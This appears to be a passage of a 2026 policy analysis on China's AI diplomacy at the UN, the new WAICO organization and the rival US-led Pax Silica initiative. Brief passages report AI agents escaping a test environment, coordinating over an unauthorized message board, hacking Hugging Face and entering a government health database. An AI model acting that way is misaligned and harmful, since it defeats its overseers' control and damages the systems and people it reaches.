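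Nothing Fu said on 5 May would oblige a country to adopt such rules. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's diplomacy may be "more performative than substantive", and they consider exports of Chinese data centres, networks and models a more important channel. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and hires Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese rules because they come with the purchase. The Group of Friends could contribute by introducing officials to suppliers.

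### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and did not originate with China. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* recounts that member states agreed in the compact, in September 2024, to create them. Member states then negotiated the details for months, and the General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

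Song Haitao, who spoke at the July briefing, is a Chinese member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews existing research and reports once a year. Like all 40 members, he serves in a personal capacity, so he does not formally represent Beijing on the panel. Members serve for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

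The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* says the Dialogue is for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice and lessons learned. For example, a country could explain there how it tests medical AI, and other countries could choose whether to adopt the method.

Negotiators limited both bodies to non-military AI in a July 2025 draft (UN, 2025), as the Assembly had done in its 2024 resolution.

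**How the Assembly appointed the panel.** António Guterres proposed 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly considered the list in February 2026. Such appointments often go through without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one, according to the UN. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, possibly only because their delegates were out of the room.

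China voted for the panel, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote showed how isolated the United States was on this question, but the majority included governments that distrust China. They supported a panel of independent experts, so their votes are weak evidence of how they view Xi's proposals.

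Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu set out China's position on the Dialogue when the UN launched the forum in New York on 25 September 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), he asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" for all countries, and opposed using AI to maintain hegemony.

The call for equal decision-making fits the Assembly, where every country has one vote, better than the Dialogue, where there is little to decide. If governments started to negotiate rules in the Dialogue, giving each country one vote would favour developing countries, which are the majority of UN members and the main audience for China's offers.

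The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in early July 2026, ten days before the Shanghai conference. Guterres asked for a global governance mechanism and for any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, spoke about sexual deepfakes, most of which target women and girls.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says that the Dialogue itself "called for" such a system. The report describes speeches and general demands but no vote or negotiated text, so the sentence probably summarizes what participants wanted. The next yearly session of the Dialogue is due in 2027.

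The panel presented its first report in Geneva after writing it in three months. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao (2026) highlighted the report's passage on the "AI divide". According to Xiao, the panel found that the divide increasingly depends on who can shape AI's future, not only on who has access to it. Pakistan's ambassador made a similar point at the July briefing when he asked for the means to build AI in addition to finished products.

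Xiao, a vice dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then lists export controls on advanced chips among the new barriers, moving from a scientific finding to a complaint about American policy. The panel is useful to China, even though China does not control it, because independent experts can establish that a gap exists and Chinese commentators can add their own explanation of who is to blame.

The panel's work can also be awkward for governments and companies. In a brief published in September, as the Assembly's new session opened, it described how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had escaped their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If a Chinese company's agents did the same, the panel would have equal reason to publish the details, and this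 would test Beijing's support for independent assessment more than the OpenAI case did.

In August 2026 China hosted a "United Nations Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" in Xi'an, which is easy to confuse with the Global Dialogue. The UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, attended. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, Sun (2026) went through Xi's four observations in order, quoting the Shanghai speech under each, and repeated Ma's three demands for equality almost word for word.

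### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state on matters of peace and security. It has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most of its meetings end without a resolution. On 23 September 2026 it held a briefing, a meeting where invited experts and member states make statements.

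France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Hugging Face attack had made the subject urgent, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

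#### What the experts asked for

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

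A common definition of an incident would matter in practice. An agent in a Brazilian bank might, for example, copy itself to an outside server. If Brazil counts that as an incident and Japan does not, a Japanese bank using the same model may never hear of it.

Sam Altman, head of the American AI company OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

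#### What Fu said

Fu began with trade and technology. According to Xinhua, he said every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its needs and market rules. He warned that exclusive groups would split technical standards and leave countries with systems that cannot work together.

A right to choose would help a government that wants to buy Chinese servers despite American pressure not to, and it would help Chinese suppliers just as much. Fu spoke of a right that belongs to countries, which leaves each government free to decide which models its citizens may use. China does this itself. Wong and Fedasiuk note that companies must register a model and make it reflect "core socialist values" before offering it to the public.

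China also plans to restrict others' choices through the export controls it proposed just over three weeks after the speech. Chinese officials can defend these controls as security measures, but American officials defend their chip controls the same way.

On risk, Fu asked countries to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. Cross-border cooperation could include the incident reports that Bengio and Altman wanted. It is unclear from Xinhua's account whether Fu supported that proposal.

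Fu then turned to military AI, which both the 2024 resolution and WAICO's founding agreement exclude. He asked governments to act prudently, avoid an arms race and never use AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. He said humans must always have the power to make the final decision.

At UN talks on military AI on 15 June, China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, had instead said that all "relevant" weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The two standards can lead to different results. If an officer approves a list of targets in the morning and a swarm of drones attacks them over the next ten hours, a human has made the final decision, but the drones are under human control at all times only if the officer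 can still watch them and call them back. Shen did not say which systems count as relevant.

Shen asked for the UN to play an "appropriate role" in governing military AI, which is much weaker than "main channel". China has a large army and its own military AI programmes, so it has more to lose from strong UN rules in this field than from strong UN language about training and development.

*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), a report in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, includes two points missing from Xinhua's Chinese account. Fu warned major powers against using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and China called for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. The second point is firmer than Fu's answer at the July briefing, where he had balanced the dangers of unregulated companies against those of too many rules.

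#### How other members responded

Xinhua and the other reports show four different positions among the permanent members besides China.

| Member | Position on 23 September | Compared with China's |
|---|---|---|
| France | The speed of development must match people's ability to understand and control the risks; countries should write rules together within the UN | Close on the UN's role, but more focused on the most capable models |
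| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure safety and make AI companies transparent | Close on regulating companies |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause; dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | Opposed on global rules |
| Russia | Each state should decide on human control at national level; talks should be between governments and based on consensus | Close on the role of governments, cooler on common rules |

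Liberia was one of the Council's elected members. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organizing a collective defence. He warned against both too much and too little regulation, much as Fu had in July.

France and China both want a global mechanism under the UN, which gives China a partner from outside its usual circle. But they would probably use it for different purposes. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and an obvious remedy is to limit access to the most capable models. China wants open source and fewer barriers between countries. A rule against publishing the weights of very capable models would immediately bring the two into conflict.

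The Council is unlikely to settle such questions. The United States could veto any resolution that set up global controls, and Russia's demand for consensus would give every state a veto in other forums. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached outside the UN's universal processes. For now, cooperation on the most urgent risks may advance faster between the two countries with the leading models than at the UN.

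Fu returned to the Council on 24 November for a debate on technology and conflict. He asked governments to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xi had made the same complaint, but press reports of Fu's July briefing and September speech did not mention it. Its return in November suggests that Beijing had not dropped it.

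### Which phrases have entered a UN text

China's phrases have appeared in UN documents since the UN circulated Xi's 2023 initiative at the request of China's mission, but they become UN language only if member states adopt them. The table compares China's main phrases and ideas from 2026 with the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. The July column is based on Xinhua and China Daily, and the September column on Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

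| Phrase or idea | Xi, 17 July | Fu, 31 July | Fu, 23 September | Resolution 78/311, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People-centred" | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes, about the information society; AI should be "human-centric" |
| "For the positive and for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but "for good for all" |
| Capacity-building or narrowing the AI gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main subject |
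| Cultural diversity | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes, including languages in training data |
| UN as the "main channel" | No, "important role" | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI under human control | Yes | Yes | For military decisions | No |
| A global framework with broad consensus, soon | Yes | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Against "overstretching" security or exclusive groups | Yes | Not reported | Yes, exclusive groups | No |

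China took up language that was already common at the UN, which made its draft easier to accept. The overlap between the Assembly's text and Xi's speech in the first four rows looks like a success for China, but the resolution is two years older than the speech, and some of its wording is older than Xi's first AI initiative. Governments agreed on a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society at a UN summit in Geneva in 2003, and the UN's telecommunications agency has held a summit called AI for Good since 2017.

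The resolution is sometimes more specific than Xi was. Xi named no measure for cultural diversity, but the Assembly had asked governments to take account of many languages in the data they use to train models.

China's English slogan has moved away from the UN's wording. Until the spring of 2026, Chinese diplomats usually spoke of AI "for good and for all", which is very close to the Assembly's "for good for all". Fu still used the phrase on 5 May. The newer slogan, "for the positive and for good", drops the idea that everyone should benefit, which is the part most attractive to developing countries.

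By contrast, Chinese officials have used "main channel" more often and more broadly over time. Fu spoke of the UN's "central role" in May 2026 and called it the "main channel and the main platform" in July. Sun used "main channel" in Xi'an in August, and Fu used it again in September. By 24 November, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology in general. These examples all come from Chinese speeches.

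An older theme in China's statements is that AI should not be reserved for a few. Fu told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people", according to Zhang's China Daily report, *China’s envoy* (2024). In May 2026 he said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and the wealthy, and he repeated this in September. The 2024 resolution similarly calls for "equal opportunities" to design and use AI.

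Chinese officials sometimes do not distinguish clearly between their own texts and the UN's. In Xi'an, Sun listed the 2024 resolution alongside China's action plan for capacity-building, its "AI+" initiative and the founding of WAICO as steps China had taken to carry out Xi's proposals. Any of the UN's 193 members could have forced a vote on the resolution. China wrote the action plan and the "AI+" initiative itself, and WAICO belongs to the states that join it. A listener who did not know this could easily think the General Assembly had approved all four.

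China could try to get "main channel" adopted by putting it in a draft resolution. Given the vote on the scientific panel, the United States would probably ask for a recorded vote, and might win over some allies who accept a UN panel but not a leading UN role in governing AI. The resolution might still pass comfortably, since most Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority. But China would lose the unanimity that made the 2024 resolution so useful to it, and the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, would be on record as opposed.

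## Whether the new organization supports the UN or competes with it

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. American officials want neither organization to govern AI, and several Western researchers expect Beijing to use WAICO to influence UN debates or the rules that AI companies must follow. WAICO could compete with the UN by promoting rules that conflict with the UN's or, less visibly, by drawing away the money and officials that UN programmes need.

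### China's case

Chinese officials describe a division of labour in which the UN leads and WAICO does practical work. On 17 July Wang Yi told António Guterres that one of WAICO's three purposes was to support the UN's "primary role" in AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Fu Cong made the same case in New York two weeks later. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because the General Assembly told UN agencies to help developing countries with AI but gave them no new money. If WAICO paid for a course for Laotian farm officials that no UN agency could afford, the UN would lose nothing.

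The founding agreement supports this case only weakly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but such wording is common. NATO's founding treaty also affirms the Charter's purposes, but NATO does not take instructions from the UN.

Article 3 is more specific: Magliveras reports that it lists "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" among WAICO's functions. The clause does not specify whether WAICO or the UN should change its position. If governments at the UN came to favour mandatory tests for advanced models while WAICO's Council recommended voluntary ones, the Council could change its recommendation, or WAICO's members could try to change the UN's position.

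The two organizations' practical work also overlaps. In Shanghai, Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. He also promised to recommend a Global Fund for AI soon, according to the United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). China could connect the two efforts by running WAICO courses through the UN network and paying into the fund. If it funded only WAICO, the UN fund would lose an obvious donor.

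### Guterres's support and its limits

Guterres attended the signing ceremony and, in his speech the next day, called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He then said that every nation needed a seat at the table and that "the table has now been built" through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's own forum.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him on the "natural development" and the seat at the table but stops before the sentence about the Global Dialogue, so readers could easily conclude he meant WAICO.

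Guterres also asked all governments, not WAICO in particular, for common approaches to testing AI, governance "anchored in international law" and protection of human rights. These requests go further than WAICO's rules for joining, which set no human rights standard.

The strongest endorsement comes from the Chinese ministry's account of Guterres's meeting with Wang. According to the ministry, Guterres said the UN was ready to "support the WAICO in playing an important role". He made no such promise in his speech. He may well have made it in private, but governments tend to choose the most favourable wording when they write these accounts. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how closely the UN Secretariat works with WAICO. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was more guarded at the July briefing, where he said he wanted the UN to remain the "inclusive home" for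 AI governance.

### Formal ties to the UN

An organization outside the UN system can establish a formal link with it in several ways.

| Tie | What it allows | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Observer status in the General Assembly | Attending the Assembly's meetings and speaking there, without a vote | The General Assembly, after its legal committee has considered the request |
| Relationship agreement | Regular cooperation, such as exchanging documents, attending each other's meetings and reporting to the UN | The General Assembly and the organization's own governing body |
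| Working arrangement | Joint projects with a particular UN office or agency | Usually just the two secretariats |

Observer status in the UN General Assembly is open to intergovernmental organizations whose work concerns the Assembly. To apply, some of an organization's members ask the Secretary-General to put the request on the agenda, then submit a draft resolution to the Assembly's legal committee. Nine countries did this for the Digital Cooperation Organization in June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the Digital Cooperation Organization in the General Assembly*, and the Assembly granted the request that December. Two of the nine, Oman and Pakistan, have since signed the WAICO agreement, so WAICO could draw on their experience.

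Other organizations that China helped to found have become observers fairly quickly. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization did so in 2004, three years after its founding, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2018, just under three years after it opened.

The United States could oppose a request from WAICO but could not veto it. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, even though the United States voted against it. It was the only country to do so, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But the legal committee prefers to decide by consensus, and objections can hold up a request for years. The organization of Turkic states first applied in 2011, and the committee has repeatedly postponed its request.

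A relationship agreement would be better evidence for China's case, because it could give WAICO duties towards the UN. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports to the General Assembly every year under its 1957 agreement with the UN.

**A working arrangement** is the easiest to make. For example, WAICO's Secretariat could agree, without a vote in the Assembly, to train officials jointly with the UN's telecommunications agency. Such an agreement would show that the two can cooperate on a project, but not give the UN any say over WAICO's other work.

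WAICO does not appear to have applied for observer status. The "institutional cooperation" that Fu offered in July could refer to any of these ties, but WAICO cannot establish them until it legally exists. The lack of a formal link would therefore be a sign of rivalry only if WAICO operated for several years without seeking any.

### Whether the UN leaves a gap

Magliveras argues that WAICO matters because the UN has done so little. He writes that General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the two new UN bodies cannot produce binding rules on AI, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. He thinks AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. He expects newcomers to try to take over that role because the UN is "in tatters".

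If WAICO did produce binding rules, he adds, the UN could hardly keep it out of the Global Dialogue. If the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were asked to draft a legal instrument, it would have to build on WAICO's work.

His description of the UN's weakness is fair. The Global Dialogue's future is insecure, since the General Assembly has so far given it a mandate for only one more session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The rest of his argument is less convincing. WAICO is likely to produce recommendations, as the UN does, but for far fewer countries. The Scientific Panel would need a new mandate to draft law.

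Governments can already join a treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, completed it in 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. Magliveras notes that fewer than half of the eligible states have signed it and none has ratified it. This suggests that the main obstacle to binding rules is governments' reluctance to accept them, and a new organization in Shanghai would face the same reluctance.

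WAICO has a better chance of filling the gap in practical help. Brookings reports that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the Global Dialogue, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. An organization that focuses on training and technology would give governments what they most want, but it would leave much of the safety work to others.

### Three predictions about Chinese influence

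Western analysts worry less that WAICO will replace the UN than that Beijing will use it to gain influence over votes, markets or rules.

**Votes at the UN.** Basu argues that China used to gain influence mainly by exporting networks, surveillance equipment and the technical standards that came with them. He writes that it is now also trying to reshape international norms and institutions to suit a state-centred approach to AI, and that American withdrawal makes this easier. Early in 2026 the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

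The treaty signed two months after his essay supports part of this, since China now has an institution as well as products to offer. But his prediction does not describe a rival to the UN. The EU's members also agree on positions before they vote in New York, which is worth the effort only because UN decisions matter to them. If WAICO worked the same way, China would want the UN to stay important.

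The 38 founding members would also need votes from other countries to reach a majority in the 193-member Assembly. They may not vote together either, since Brazil, Indonesia and Belarus have very different political systems and WAICO's known rules don't oblige them to take a common position elsewhere.

Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's approach wholesale. He points out that India and Indonesia have blocked websites and shut down the internet mainly for domestic reasons, so rules that resemble China's are not proof of Chinese influence. He also observed that developing countries had not backed China's new institution. They have since signed its treaty, but it imposes so few obligations that signing it does not mean they accept China's view of AI.

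Wong and Fedasiuk are more concerned with markets for American companies. They fear other countries will copy China's rule on training data, which requires developers to check 4,000 items from each source and reject the whole source if more than 5 per cent (200 items) contain banned information. Chinese models already comply, so their developers would have an advantage over American companies in countries that adopted the rule.

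Wong and Fedasiuk write that Chinese rules could spread through technical standards bodies and regional agreements as well as through sales of Chinese equipment. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about whether such numbers reflect expertise or an effort to file as many proposals as possible.

The danger to American companies is plausible, but it does not depend on WAICO. Wong and Fedasiuk wrote before the signing and do not mention WAICO, and China can sell data centres and send experts to standards meetings without it. Their comparison with the EU, where Apple and Meta delayed products because of European rules, also shows that any large regulator can cause such problems.

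WAICO would add to the problem and compete directly with the UN's telecommunications agency if its members agreed on technical standards that differed from the agency's. If WAICO instead helped poorer members take part in the agency's standards meetings, China could fairly claim to be supporting the UN.

Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to join the negotiations on AI rules instead of leaving them to China. Their advice is based on the view, which Basu shares, that Chinese influence depends partly on American absence.

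*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that China's attempt to set rules would have little appeal without its models. Kimi K3 was then in the top three of one performance ranking and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House also reports that a Chinese official privately described plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

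Governments have a reason to listen to China because its models are good, but that gives China no authority over anyone. A developer in Nairobi who downloads Kimi K3 has not accepted Chinese rules on AI. Chatham House identifies two other weaknesses in China's position: Beijing might restrict foreign access to its models, and it has no comprehensive policy for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The export rules that China proposed in October exempt models that are already public, so the risk to foreign access has so far proved smaller than Chatham House feared.

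Chatham House also argues that "human control" in practice means control by Communist Party bodies. That may be true inside China, but WAICO's other members would decide who controls AI in their own countries.

Participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. However, ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

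### The American position

The US government opposes global AI governance through either WAICO or the UN, so its objection is not that WAICO would weaken the UN. On 25 June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in either organization, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted private companies and partnerships among free-market countries to lead instead. Because Washington attacks both bodies, Beijing can easily present itself as the UN's defender.

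Landau was speaking at a summit of **Pax Silica**, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI and the minerals the industry needs. Ten partners joined at the June summit, including the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and Chile, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Members sign a non-binding declaration. The United States encourages them to work on joint projects and coordinate their export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*.

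One early project would give shipments of chips and minerals digital proof of their origin, starting with Panama's ports. The State Department plans three funding agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. Brookings reports that several participants in its discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours economic growth over restrictive regulation. Signing it is largely symbolic.

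| | WAICO | Pax Silica | Joint Statement | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started by | China | United States | United States | UN General Assembly |
| Participants | 38 founding members | 24 signatories | 35 signatories | Open to all UN members and others |
| Legal form | Treaty, apparently not yet in force | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement | Assembly resolution |
| Main subject | Capacity-building and policy coordination | Supply chains | Light regulation and growth | Discussion of AI governance |

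Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the dates do not support the view that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, attributes that view to some American policy circles.

WAICO and Pax Silica also do different work. *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, distinguishes WAICO's focus on rules and training from Pax Silica's focus on supply chains, even though the paper is hostile to WAICO and Ukraine is at war with one of WAICO's founders. A country could in principle train its officials through WAICO and sell its minerals through Pax Silica.

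Washington has become less willing to accept this. In January, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, still rejected a "purity test" for partners, saying the United States would "quickly run out of friends" with one, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026).

By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. The draft did not name China, and the department had not yet sent it. China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would hold back AI around the world.

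In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report, does not describe this as a response to WAICO. But the agreement shows that Washington prefers small groups of partners to organizations open to every country.

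### The EU, India and other absent governments

The EU has not joined WAICO, but it does not share Washington's view of global rules either. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany and Canada joined the call, but the United States did not (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). These governments are evidently willing to consider a new international organization for AI, but they asked for oversight of powerful models, while WAICO mainly offers training and cooperation.

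The EU is also wary of depending on the United States. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the EU stressed its "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology it relies on, after the American order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. Helberg criticized that idea at the summit where the EU joined Pax Silica, arguing that countries should specialize and cooperate instead of each trying to control every layer of technology.

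India signed the Joint Statement in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Signing shows that India is comfortable with an American text on growth and light regulation. It is weak evidence of India's opinion of WAICO, whose founding agreement opened for signature three weeks later.

The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS country missing from WAICO's list, has described its aims more directly. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios during the June summit that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also said it was important for the United States itself that other countries could use American technology.

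### Why some governments work with both sides

As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. It has minerals that chipmakers need, strong economic ties with China and Russia, and a long-standing policy of good relations with all the major powers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). It may gain American investment from Pax Silica, and training and open models from WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

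Other governments can benefit from both sides without joining both organizations. Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined Pax Silica in June. They also belong to CELAC, one of the regional groupings for which Xi promised an AI application centre a month later.

Working with both powers protects a country if one of them changes its policy. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but questions whether governments should rely on Trump's policies, which might not last. The American order against Anthropic gave governments a concrete reason for caution. Brookings reports that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

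This balance is getting harder to keep, especially in Southeast Asia, where China and the US are both seeking members. NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) quotes Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, as saying that Washington and Beijing have applied pressure before but are now "much more prepared" to do so publicly.

The United States can exert strong pressure by restricting exports of AI chips, which need replacing every few years. The Emirati company G42 removed equipment from China's Huawei as it moved closer to Washington. But if the United States expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, it would lose a supplier of the minerals it wants. bne IntelliNews notes that the draft letter also did not define what counts as a conflicting commitment or set a penalty.

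Kazakhstan can also avoid openly choosing between China and the United States by delaying ratification of the WAICO agreement. China would still regard it as a founding member, but it could tell Washington that it was not yet bound. Kazakhstan's ratification would be one of the two more that WAICO appears to need.
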